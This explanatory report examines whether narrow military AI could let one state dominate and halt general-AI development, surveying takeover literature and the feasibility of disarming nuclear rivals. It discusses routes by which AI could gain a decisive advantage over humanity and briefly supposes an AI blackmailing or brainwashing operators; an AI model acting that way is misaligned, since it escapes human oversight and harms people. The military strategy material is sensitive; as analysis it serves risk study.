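# Dominance through narrow military AI, and whether it makes uncontrolled general AI more or less likely

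## What is the scenario, and where does the idea come from?

Dominance through narrow military AI is a scenario from the literature on AI risk. One party, most likely a large state, builds AI systems that are extremely good at a few military or espionage tasks, such as breaking codes or locating an enemy's missiles. These systems put it so far ahead that no other power can resist it. It then stops developing AI and makes everyone else stop too, before anyone has built a machine that can handle any subject as well as a person can. Some writers see this as a way to keep such a machine from ever escaping human control. Others expect the attempt to push rivals to build one faster, or the halt to break down.

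Narrow AI is very capable in one or a few fields but cannot do most other mental work. A program that picks out tanks in satellite pictures is narrow, however well it does so. General AI does most mental work at least as well as skilled people; older texts call it "strong AI" or "AGI", for artificial general intelligence. Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. These writers worry most about uncontrolled general AI, meaning a general AI or superintelligence that its makers cannot correct or switch off and that pursues aims they did not intend. In this report, "the leader" is the party that is ahead, and its "rivals" are the others. "The stop" is the leader's halt to its own work towards general AI, together with whatever it does to make others halt.

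### Bostrom's yardstick

The standard account of how far ahead the leader has to be comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives his definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom paired it with the idea of a singleton, a single decision-making agency for the whole world that is strong enough to solve all major problems of global coordination. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage may or may not use it to create a singleton. The scenario requires the leader to do so, at least for AI, because keeping every laboratory on earth from building general AI is an extremely hard global coordination problem.

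Bostrom was asking about AI projects, though, and his reasons for taking the possibility seriously do not easily apply to a state with better software. In the past technology races he looked at, the leading project was only a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A lead that small could become decisive if the technology suddenly began to improve very fast, because the second project might still be far inferior when the first reached superintelligence. Narrow AI would not enlarge a small lead in this way, or at least nobody in this literature claims that it would. A state that relies on it has to get the rest of its lead from its arsenal, its money and its intelligence services.

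The idea had critics from the start, even as applied to AI projects. In a guest section of Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that new technologies usually spread through the whole world before a small group can do much with them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. That figure does not apply to a superpower, which starts from a far larger base, and Christiano acknowledged that in wartime a technology may stay inside one country or coalition. But he expected sharing within coalitions to continue until at most a handful of competing factions were left, and a handful is still too many because the scenario requires a single one.

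People applied the idea to states instead of AI projects anyway, largely because of the rivalry between the United States and China. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* calls the premise the "theoretical DSA-AI thesis", which holds that someone could develop an AI technology that would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage. Those who argue that the United States must get powerful AI before China does rely on this premise, often without stating it. The thesis doesn't specify whether the technology is narrow or general, but the scenario here depends on that difference.

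### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The idea of using a limited AI to hold back more dangerous ones predates Bostrom's book. Goertzel (2011; journal version 2012), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a machine that would keep the planet under control while people worked out how to build a benign superintelligence. Goertzel develops general AI himself and did not want to stop the technology permanently. His Nanny would have worldwide surveillance systems and a large force of robots. Its builders would give it a strong inhibition against changing its own goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence, and a mandate to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number he called somewhat arbitrary.

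Goertzel's case rests on five premises. The first is that people cannot in practice halt the advance of technology. The second is that this advance lets individuals and small groups do more damage with less skill and money. The third is that human institutions are becoming less able to monitor these developments and intervene. The fourth is that a Nanny is much easier to build than a superintelligence that will reliably turn out well. The fifth, a value judgement, is that a permanent limit on new technology would be undesirable. Goertzel called the first four likely rather than certain.

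How the Nanny comes to power matters most for the later idea. Goertzel conceded that it would require a world government of sorts, and he saw two conceivable ways to get there. The most powerful governments could cooperate far more closely than they do today, or one party could install the Nanny without anyone's permission. He had little faith in voluntary restraint without enforcement. If the United States gave up AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, he wrote, China and Russia would most likely see a fantastic opportunity rather than an example to follow.

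The weak point is that the Nanny is itself a general AI, which Goertzel imagined as perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, relay the objection of Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making such a machine safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. Goertzel had a partial answer. He argued that power corrupts people because of human psychology, and that a machine designed to pursue fixed goals has no reason to turn selfish. He admitted that it might still misread those goals and that the project would carry some risk. The objection seems serious, because anyone who can build a Nanny that reliably does as intended has already solved most of the problem it was supposed to buy time for.

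### Sotala's crucial capabilities

A less intelligent guardian AI would be easier to control, if it could be strong enough for the job. The researcher Kaj Sotala's 2016 paper *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* gave a reason to think it could, although the paper was about danger from AI, not guardians. It listed four ways AIs might gain a decisive advantage over humanity. Three are sudden leaps in the power of a general AI. In the fourth, firms and governments gradually hand over tasks to machines, starting with simple ones, because machines are cheaper or better, until large parts of society depend on them. Sotala added that engineers often have to redesign a narrow system for each new task, so the work left after a wave of automation is the work that needs flexibility. The reward for building general AI therefore grows as narrow AI succeeds, which makes it harder to stop at narrow AI.

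Two years later, Sotala went further in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. He argued that certain "crucial capabilities" could lead to catastrophe, and that they could appear anywhere on the path from near-term narrow AI to full superintelligence. He reasoned that people fear a superintelligence because it would, by assumption, have the abilities needed to take over the world, so a system with only those abilities would be just as dangerous. The obvious candidates are skill in manipulating people, in cyberwarfare or in biological warfare. How much skill is enough depends on the defences the system faces, so there is no fixed threshold.

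The same work introduced a lesser advantage, the major strategic advantage, which Sotala (2018) defines in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* as one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". He meant the term to cover cases such as an AI that acts too early and fails to take over, but still kills hundreds of millions of people.

This is a measure of harm, which is a poor guide to the power to rule. A state with a large nuclear arsenal arguably has a major strategic advantage already, yet it cannot make its rivals close their laboratories. A leader with only a major advantage can threaten and destroy, but it needs something close to a decisive advantage to impose a stop on other great powers.

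### Turchin's Narrow AI Nanny

Bostrom and Sotala were mostly concerned with an AI that gains an advantage for itself. In *Narrow AI Nanny* (2018), Alexey Turchin, who writes on global catastrophic risks, gave the advantage to the AI's human owners and combined this idea with Goertzel's guardian. He assumes that a safe self-improving superintelligence is impossible, so nobody should build one. Stopping others from building one would require a means of control over the whole world, which he thinks only AI could provide. He therefore proposes using an AI whose strength comes from large amounts of data and other resources instead of general intelligence.

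The likeliest owner, in his view, is the secret service of a nuclear superpower, such as the American National Security Agency, which could add narrow AI to the weapons, money and sources of information that its state already has. His favourite precedent is the electromechanical "bombe" with which Alan Turing and his colleagues attacked the German Enigma cipher. The plan then has four steps:

1. The leader gains a decisive advantage and knows that it is decisive.
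2. It uses the advantage to take over the world.
3. It sets up a global surveillance system, which Turchin calls AI Police, to watch for unauthorised AI research and for other dangers such as biological weapons.
4. It bans advanced AI research altogether, or advances it slowly along some safe path.

Turchin presents this as the most logical course for a hypothetical rational agent, but says it is "not what we recommend". He warns that carrying it out could be "dangerous and immoral", and that it amounts to starting a war against the whole world without the overwhelming superiority that only superintelligence could guarantee. He would much prefer a United Nations committee for the prevention of global risks, but doubts that countries will form one without a shared fright, such as an incoming asteroid or a dangerous pandemic. In his conclusion, however, he writes that an approach based on narrow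 AI, whatever its risks, might be the only chance to stop a hostile superintelligence.

The plan's first step requires a decisive advantage, but Turchin grants that most of the methods he describes would yield only a major one, and that the smaller the advantage, the riskier and more violent its use. He also expects any decisive advantage from narrow AI to be temporary, lasting perhaps no more than a year. In that time the leader would have to subdue the other great powers and build a system of control that outlasts its technical lead. The plan also makes little sense without the small window of opportunity that Turchin saw in 2018, when he judged that narrow AI was advancing while general AI lagged behind.

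### Does the literature describe the whole sequence?

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, a long catalogue of AI catastrophes by Turchin and Denkenberger, contains only the beginning of the scenario in which a state wins through narrow AI, stops, and later meets an uncontrolled general AI. Its main table lists a decisive strategic advantage through narrow AI under humans who "rationally" take risks, meaning people who accept a small chance of disaster for their own gain. The paper describes the forceful unification of the world under one government, which promises to prevent other global risks, including more complex AIs.

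Turchin and Denkenberger warn that this unification could end in an oppressive global dictatorship, or in the collapse of a society too complex and fragile to last. They separately warn that a long delay of powerful AI, perhaps out of fear of superintelligence, would leave humanity exposed to engineered pandemics and other dangers. Their discussion of narrow AI does not describe a stop that gives way to an uncontrolled general AI. Their work therefore supports the first half of the scenario and identifies some harms of a stop, but the claim that a stop would fail in this way needs support from elsewhere.

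The 2019 paper by Turchin and colleagues is more hopeful about the same opening. Its list of possible global solutions to the AI safety problem includes a world unified by a nuclear power that has used narrow AI to improve its ability to strike first. It also sorts AI Nannies into four levels: a surveillance network with little intelligence that enforces a ban, a data-driven AI run as an international project, a network of narrow AIs that acts as police, and the machine Goertzel originally proposed. Only the last raises the full problem of controlling a superhuman mind. The paper also warns that plans to seize power with the first advanced AI give states a motive to militarise the technology, and that even the intention to build such a system may provoke others.

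### Three versions of the stop

Writers who discuss the scenario sometimes mean different kinds of stop, and what happens next depends heavily on the motive for stopping.

In Turchin's plan, the leader stops in order to prevent general AI. It understands the danger, seeks power partly for that reason, and has a strong incentive to apply the ban to its own laboratories. This version would do the most good if it worked, but it also assumes the most about the leader, which must value preventing a speculative danger above the further gains from more advanced AI.

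A leader may also stop because it has what it wanted. Turchin considers a takeover more likely to serve nationalistic or sectarian goals than to prevent superintelligence, and he expects such a victor to keep underestimating the safety problem. He still thinks it would put other AI projects under control, because it would have learned from its own victory how much power narrow AI can give. That gives the victor less reason to restrain itself than to restrain its rivals, and its own halt would last only as long as it stayed content.

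A leader may also intend to stop advancing its AI but continue anyway. Turchin's fourth step allows slow progress along a safe path as an alternative to stopping. He thinks a world government that renounces advanced AI may fail to foresee later dangers, while one that develops it faces new problems of control, which it may be poorly suited to solve. A leader could end up developing advanced AI without ever deciding to break its word, by making its surveillance a little more capable each year to keep up with the people it watches. The scenario would then end with a general AI held by an actor that has no rival left to check it.

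### The conditions

Sotala began his 2016 post with a complaint that critics make about arguments for AI risk: they string together a series of events, each of which has to occur. His answer was that an AI could gain the upper hand by several separate routes, so that blocking one of them is not enough. Dominance followed by a stop has no such spare routes. As a way of preventing uncontrolled general AI, it needs every one of these conditions:

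- Narrow AI can give one party a decisive advantage.
- That party can build it without also building general AI, or most of what general AI requires.
- Rivals do not forestall it by catching up, striking first or rushing to general AI themselves.
- The leader recognises its advantage and uses it.
- Having won, it stops its own work towards general AI and makes others stop.
- The stop holds for as long as nobody knows how to build general AI safely.

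## Could AI short of general intelligence give one country a decisive military advantage?

Military dominance comes in two degrees, and only the greater one would meet the first of these conditions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls the lesser degree "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can project power widely and subdue its adversaries but is still deterred by their nuclear weapons. A state might gain it with weapons such as a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics, or next-generation drones. The greater degree is a "strategic monopoly", in which one state also cancels its rivals' nuclear deterrent and can do as it likes with them. That would require something like sensors that can find submarines anywhere in the ocean, an AI that pinpoints every mobile missile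 launcher, or a shield that stops any retaliatory strike.

In military terms, Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage is roughly a strategic monopoly. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale, an AI policy researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, writes that a state would have such an advantage if it could disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. That is a high bar, because nine states have nuclear weapons, and a leading state that could disarm China would still face Russia's arsenal.

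### Why the nuclear deterrent matters so much

A nuclear power is fairly safe from conquest as long as it has a second-strike capability, meaning it can answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons that survived it. The political scientist James Fearon explains why in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. In earlier wars, a state usually had to defeat the enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy those cities straight away, even if its own army is losing. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet no great power can safely invade it.

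Fearon compares a conflict between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, where size, strength and skill decide the outcome. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger opponent.

A leader with subnuclear dominance could therefore win disputes over things its rivals care about only moderately. A stop is unlikely to be one of those things, because a great power would probably see an order to admit foreign inspectors to its laboratories as a threat to its survival.

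To go further, the leader has to defeat the rival's second strike. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described three ways to do this. The leader could destroy the rival's entire arsenal at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the networks through which the rival's leaders order a launch. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation. A real attempt would probably combine all three, because good defences can make up for an imperfect strike.

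### Finding submarines

Submarines are the part of an arsenal most likely to survive because they are so hard to find. An attacker has to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar almost completely. Low-frequency sound travels far, but currents, layers of water and shipping noise distort it or drown it out. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other underwater.

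AI could help by combining faint signals that mean little separately. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy sketched a system that merges sonar with data from magnetic detectors, which pick up the disturbance a steel hull causes in the earth's magnetic field, and from radar satellites, which try to detect the slight wake a submarine leaves on the surface. Underwater drones could then follow whatever the system found. This pattern recognition is a task for narrow AI, but building and maintaining the sensors and drones is a huge industrial project.

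A country can hide its submarines by jamming the enemy's sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Russia and China can also keep their submarines close to home, where their own sensors and ships protect them. Fearon relays a suggestion that countries worried about their missile submarines being found at sea could move them into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where no enemy vessel can follow.

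The American navy had a one-sided advantage at sea from the 1960s to the 1980s. It was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits to reach the open ocean. But Winter-Levy says it was never good enough for a "splendid" first strike, which would leave the enemy unable to retaliate. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attack that misses one submarine has failed by most standards. He also cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

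Twenty years may be a poor guide if AI speeds up research itself. In *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI imagine that, by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. They offer this as an illustration, not a prediction. The scenario also involves a different kind of AI, one that does physics research rather than picking submarines out of sonar data.

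### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry missiles on heavy trucks that drive from one hiding place to the next. Militaries have long hoped that computers would help target these missiles. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, told Army Technology that an American project of the 1980s, the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, aimed to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into nuclear targeting plans.

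The task suits narrow AI better than any other on the list. An online essay, *AI and ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), describes it as a problem of separating signal from noise, which machine learning does unusually well. The United States probably has more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts can read. China shows its launchers in public parades, which gives developers pictures to train a program on. In most published models, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so a program could save warheads for other targets by shrinking that area, even without finding the exact spot.

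Small improvements could matter politically long before they made a first strike possible. After a series of workshops in 2017, RAND concluded that even modest improvements in combining data on enemy missiles could substantially undermine a state's sense of security (reported in Government Executive, 2018).

Most of the countermeasures are cheap and do not require good AI. Crews can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, drive faster, or move at night and under cloud. In a crisis, the rival could shoot down satellites to open gaps in the coverage, though that would be provocative. In *Hide and Seek*, an MIT thesis on the competition between trackers and hiders, Thomas MacDonald calculated that tracking launchers by space-based radar would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. He also found that such systems were vulnerable to countermeasures that were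 cheap or that states already had, and judged the systems unlikely to put the survival of mobile missiles in serious doubt.

A rival can also offset better tracking by building more missiles, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) warned. The report found that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their investment in finding mobile missiles.

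### A worked example with sixty launchers

A simple calculation shows why attackers need such high accuracy. Suppose a rival has 60 mobile launchers, and the attacker destroys each with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is p⁶⁰. The table gives the chance of destroying every launcher for three values of p, both for a force of 60 and for one doubled to 120.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors out of 60 | Chance that none of 60 survives | Chance that none of 120 survives |
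|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 55% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 94% | 89% |

Even with a 95 percent chance of destroying each target, the attacker would almost certainly leave the rival something to retaliate with. At 99 percent, the chance of destroying all 60 is still only 55 percent, as the table shows. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require a probability of about 99.91 percent for each target. If the rival also had six submarines at sea and the attacker had a 90 percent chance of sinking each one, the 55 percent would fall to 29 percent.

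The independence assumption is almost certainly wrong, because one cloudy night, one convincing type of decoy or one software fault would affect many launchers together. Suppose the targeting system works properly 95 percent of the time and then destroys each launcher with a probability of 99 percent, but the rival fools it the other 5 percent of the time, and the probability drops to 20 percent. The average for a single launcher is still about 95 percent, but the chance that none survives is now 52 percent instead of 5 percent. However, one attack in twenty leaves about 48 launchers intact, which would almost never happen if the failures were independent.

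Correlated failures therefore make both complete success and catastrophe more likely. They also make the odds harder to know, because an attacker can measure how often its software recognises a launcher on a test range, but not how likely the rival is to have found a trick that defeats the whole system.

### Missile defence

A defence against a large nuclear attack has to detect the launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them, all in under half an hour. Narrow AI could predict their paths faster and tell warheads from decoys more reliably. It might also help design lighter, more agile interceptors.

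The defence does not need to be perfect if the first strike has already destroyed most of the missiles. If each launcher carries one missile, the 95 percent strike in the example would leave an average of one missile in 20. A shield that stops four out of five of those would raise the chance of stopping any given missile, before or after launch, to 99 percent, which is the second row of the table.

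Even so, the side firing the missiles has most of the advantages. Decoys usually cost much less than interceptors. Hypersonic missiles can change course in flight, and a large salvo can overwhelm a system that works well against a single missile. A rival that expects the defender to watch its missile tests can alter them so that the defender trains its AI on misleading data. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States might spend around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but certainly not Russia's.

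Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles on its own. Fearon points out that a state could also bring small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory in advance and hide them there, perhaps using drug smugglers' routes. An AI that reliably caught these as well would have to do much more than guide interceptors.

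### Disabling command and control

The leading country might instead stop its rival's orders from reaching the rival's weapons. AI could help track mobile command posts and airborne headquarters, but it would most plausibly help by finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. This possibility is the most uncertain, because the rival's command networks are secret and AI is improving quickly at this kind of work.

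States protect these systems with duplicate networks, different kinds of software and equipment disconnected from outside networks. The United States uses more than 150 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications. Some command bunkers lie around 700 metres underground. AI makes no difference there, because an attacker who knows exactly where the bunkers are may still be unable to destroy them.

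Silencing the leadership may not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which could trigger retaliation if it judged that the national leadership was gone. The effects of an attack on command and control would also be temporary, because the rival would repair its networks. Such an attack makes most sense as a way to gain minutes or hours for a strike on the weapons themselves, and that strike would still require finding them all.

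### Cheap mass production

AI may also change how many weapons a country can afford and how many it can use at once. If software can fly a drone, an army no longer needs a trained pilot for each one. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), includes quantity versus quality among the four. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes one of the report's results, in which a swarm of 950 simple drones defeats a smaller number of better ones in a mathematical model that dates back to the First World War.

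The model is probably Frederick Lanchester's square law, which assumes that every fighter can fire at any enemy fighter. A larger force then does more damage per minute and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets, so its strength is the quality of each fighter multiplied by the square of their number. A side with twice as many drones can win even if each is little more than a quarter as good. This is a strong argument for cheap drones, but rivals can build them too, and no number of drones makes it safe to invade a nuclear power.

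Production could weaken nuclear deterrence if it became cheap enough. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that expense, more than physics, has so far protected countries' ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The paper uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the ratio favours the attacker. It would favour the defender if a country could build interceptors for $100,000 while its rival still paid $1 million per missile. That country could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, a constellation of radar and laser satellites to search for submarines, and fleets of underwater drones to follow them. The rival could build more silos and launchers, but would pay more for each one than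 the leading country paid to defeat it.

This is the best reply to those who rely on cheap countermeasures, although the numbers support it less well than they first appear to. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would bring his $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, but getting to $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut.

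Pimpale's evidence on costs comes from two companies that launch satellites, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up between 28 and 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 percent. Even if AI did all of that work for free, between about a third and a half of the cost would remain. Pimpale answers that much of the remainder also pays for mental work, which is included in the price of components. A device that lets a satellite measure its own orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. His argument is plausible for complicated parts made in small numbers, but it doesn't show that total costs would fall tenfold. A much richer country might not need them to fall that far, however, since it could afford to compete at equal prices.

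### Knowing a rival's secrets

Turchin's list of ways to win with narrow AI overlaps with most of these routes, and includes drone swarms, biological weapons and malware inside an enemy's nuclear controls. He relies most on "informational dominance", in which the enemy can keep no secrets while the leader keeps all of its own. The leader would know where every nuclear weapon was, and perhaps the codes to disable them. Turchin thinks this might come from spyware in every computer, quantum computers that break encryption, or microscopic robots planted in the enemy's headquarters. He also thinks it has to come before the other kinds of dominance, because without it a leader can't be sure what its rivals are capable of.

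The modest version of this is realistic. Intelligence agencies collect far more than people can read, and narrow AI can translate, sort and connect it. Winter-Levy said in the 80,000 Hours interview that such progress might be almost invisible from outside. A rival can see a country placing sensors throughout the ocean and will respond, but it may never notice that an intelligence agency has begun to understand data it already had.

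Complete transparency is much harder to achieve, partly because computation can't uncover every secret. If two people share a list of truly random numbers that is as long as the message, and use it only once, no amount of computing power will break the cipher. Fearon suggests printed tables of random codes for nuclear communications for much the same reason. He adds that a general can choose between plans by flipping a coin in private, and an AI can't find out the choice before the general makes it. Spies could still steal the tables, and an AI might help them, but they would have to do so everywhere at once.

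A rival can also plant false information for the leader to collect. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), a commentary for the American National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, suggests that deception could be a "killer app" for AI. Heitzenrater and colleagues include hiding versus finding among their four competitions, and recommend that the American military use AI to exploit mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. The leader also has forces to hide. In *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific*, Wermeling (2026) considers how America's non-nuclear mobile launchers could survive against the Chinese military, and thinks that blinding Chinese surveillance may be crucial.

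Turchin's most ambitious idea is to treat nuclear war as a game like Go and let a program find the winning strategy. He doubts this would work, because the program would need a detailed model of the world that is unlikely to exist without general AI.

### Fearon's objection

Fearon argues that no AI, however intelligent, could see through all of the countermeasures. He uses the term AGI for everything from current language models to superintelligence, because people have based claims about a military revolution on all of these. He then asks what even the most capable system would struggle to do.

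Fearon doubts that any AI system could reliably estimate a splendid first strike's chance of success, mainly because the operation is so complex. It consists of thousands of steps that depend on sensors, missiles, communications and people, and nearly all of the steps have to go right within a short time. Nobody can rehearse the whole operation against the real enemy. An AI can run simulations, but they rest on assumptions about the rival's equipment and behaviour. The rival has every reason to hide this information, and a more intelligent AI would still lack it.

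Geist, whose book on AI and nuclear war Fearon draws on, goes further and claims that combining the data from so many sensors is computationally too hard for any physically possible computer. Winter-Levy mentioned this argument to 80,000 Hours but was not sure he would go that far. Fearon's argument does not depend on Geist's claim, because an attacker who lacks the relevant facts will be uncertain however fast its computer is.

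Fearon also criticizes arguments that assume AI can do whatever the next step requires. For example, when someone suggests that an AI could hack a nuclear command system, and is told that a state can disconnect the system from outside networks, they reply that the AI could blackmail or brainwash the system's operators. Fearon admits that he has no answer to highly effective mind control, but thinks that a world where it was possible would have worse problems than the loss of nuclear deterrence.

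He concedes some advantages below that level. AI could make conventional weapons more accurate and help a country seize or hold marginal territory. A country whose AI removed every intruder from its own networks while disabling its enemy's networks could be far stronger in conventional war, at least for a time. But even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, training and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. He guesses that better surveillance and targeting would help defenders more than attackers, who are exposed when they cross open ground.

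### How good does a first strike have to be?

Fearon counts a disarming strike as a failure if a few weapons survive, and the arithmetic above is based on the same standard. Most academics agree, because they think the prospect of a Russian or Chinese counter-attack destroying even a tenth of its targets would deter any sane leader. American governments have long planned instead for what strategists call damage limitation. They aim to destroy as much of an enemy's arsenal as possible, because it is far better to lose two cities than twenty. A planner with that aim might find a 95 percent success rate quite useful, though it would be hopeless for disarming a rival completely.

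Damage limitation makes threats more believable, so AI could give the leading country more bargaining power well before it had anything like a strategic monopoly. That power probably would not be enough to force another great power to give up a technology, because the leader would be risking some of its own cities and the rival might well call its bluff.

Timing is a more serious problem for the sceptics. Countermeasures only work if the rival adopts them before the leader can strike, and governments are often slow. The danger is greatest when AI improves faster than rivals adapt, which could happen in a sudden leap to superintelligence or because a defence ministry takes years to react. Lalwani and Winter-Levy accept that this could create dangerous periods. They think testing, military doctrine and political caution would slow the leader down as well, though nobody knows by how much.

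Rivals may also react to an advantage that doesn't exist. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

### Which of these arguments concern narrow AI?

Much of the literature discusses different kinds of AI without distinguishing them. Hendrycks and colleagues introduce their list of superweapons as products of "advanced AI systems", then in the next paragraph compare a country that alone has superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They don't say which of the weapons would need superintelligence and which might be possible with narrow AI, such as a good image-recognition program. A reader could easily conclude that narrow AI leads to all of them.

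Other writers are clearer about their subject. Pruet and colleagues say they are concerned with systems capable of broad mental work, not with narrow applications such as image recognition, although they add that the boundary is blurring. Pimpale does not call his system general AI, but it would be at least very close, because it would have to do most of the work of electrical, mechanical and computer engineers, and sometimes of physicists. Turchin explicitly means narrow AI, but some of his examples, such as microscopic robots and a complete simulation of the world, would require scientific breakthroughs that narrow AI may not be able to produce.

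Narrow AI is best suited to searching for launchers, sorting intelligence, steering drones and looking for software flaws. A rival can do a good deal to counter these uses with decoys, netting, disconnected networks and more missiles. Some proposals might overwhelm such countermeasures by making whole fleets of satellites and interceptors cheap or by compressing decades of research into a few years, but they depend on AI that can do most kinds of technical work. If Fearon is right that even superintelligence would struggle to neutralize a well-prepared nuclear deterrent, narrow AI is even less likely to succeed.

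Dominance below the nuclear level is a more realistic goal for narrow AI than a strategic monopoly. A monopoly seems conceivable only against a rival with a small or badly hidden arsenal, and perhaps only for the months before that rival noticed its vulnerability. Russia has thousands of warheads on submarines, trucks, bombers and silo-based missiles, and it has already begun to build weapons that missile defences cannot stop.

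## What advantage has military AI given in real conflicts?

Wars provide firmer evidence than models do, although no one in the cases below tried to disarm a nuclear power. Turchin himself uses two of the cases, Enigma and Stuxnet, as examples. Few people today would call the machines involved AI, but the outcomes are well known. The other three cases are recent: drones in Ukraine, target selection in Gaza, and the American air campaign against Iran in 2026.

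### Enigma

During the Second World War, the German armed forces enciphered their radio messages with a machine called Enigma. The army's version had about 159 million million million possible settings, and operators changed the setting every day. Turing's bombe, a machine that was useful only against Enigma, made it practical to search these settings. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park guessed a phrase that a message probably contained, such as the opening of a weather report. The bombe then ran through the 17,576 starting positions for each order of Enigma's rotors and stopped wherever the guess produced no contradiction. Staff checked each stop by hand.

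From the middle of 1941, the British could often steer convoys around German submarines. This lasted until February 1942, when the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines an Enigma with a fourth rotor. Bletchley Park could read almost none of their messages for about ten months, until it broke the new version with the help of codebooks that British sailors took from a sinking submarine.

Turchin uses the case to argue that a leader in narrow AI could know it was ahead. He reasons that the Axis powers never mentioned any similar codebreaking and didn't switch to harder codes, as they would have done if they had anything like the bombe. Both points are doubtful. The fourth rotor made the German code harder, and German naval codebreakers were reading much of the cipher that protected Allied convoys in 1942 and early 1943. The British eventually discovered this, largely from Enigma messages,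 and replaced the cipher in June 1943. Reading an enemy's messages does help a leader measure its lead, but the British still overestimated theirs for more than a year.

Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence, thought that codebreaking had shortened the war by two to four years, though he did not think the Allies would have lost without it. The advantage also depended on the Germans not knowing about it, so the Allies had to limit how they used it. For example, before attacking a supply convoy they had learned about from decoded messages, they would often send a reconnaissance plane over it so that the Germans would think the plane had found it.

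### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged it. It infected the controllers of the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, and changed their speed until some broke, while hiding the changes from the operators. It contained no machine learning, and its makers had worked out the attack in advance from detailed knowledge of the plant.

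Stuxnet's effect is unusually easy to measure because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited Natanz regularly. Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 installed centrifuges out of service around the end of 2009. The number enriching uranium fell by a little under a quarter, from about 4,900 in mid-2009 to about 3,800 in early 2010, though the inspectors could not tell how much of the drop was due to Stuxnet. By early 2011, the number enriching uranium had passed 5,000. Monthly output of low-enriched uranium rose in 2010.

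Iran therefore lost perhaps a year's growth in its number of working machines to the worm. Once researchers had published their analysis of the worm, Iran could remove it, and any other government could study how it worked. Iran also built up its own cyber forces. Sixteen years later, keeping Iran from getting nuclear weapons was still a stated aim of the American bombing campaign.

### Drones in Ukraine

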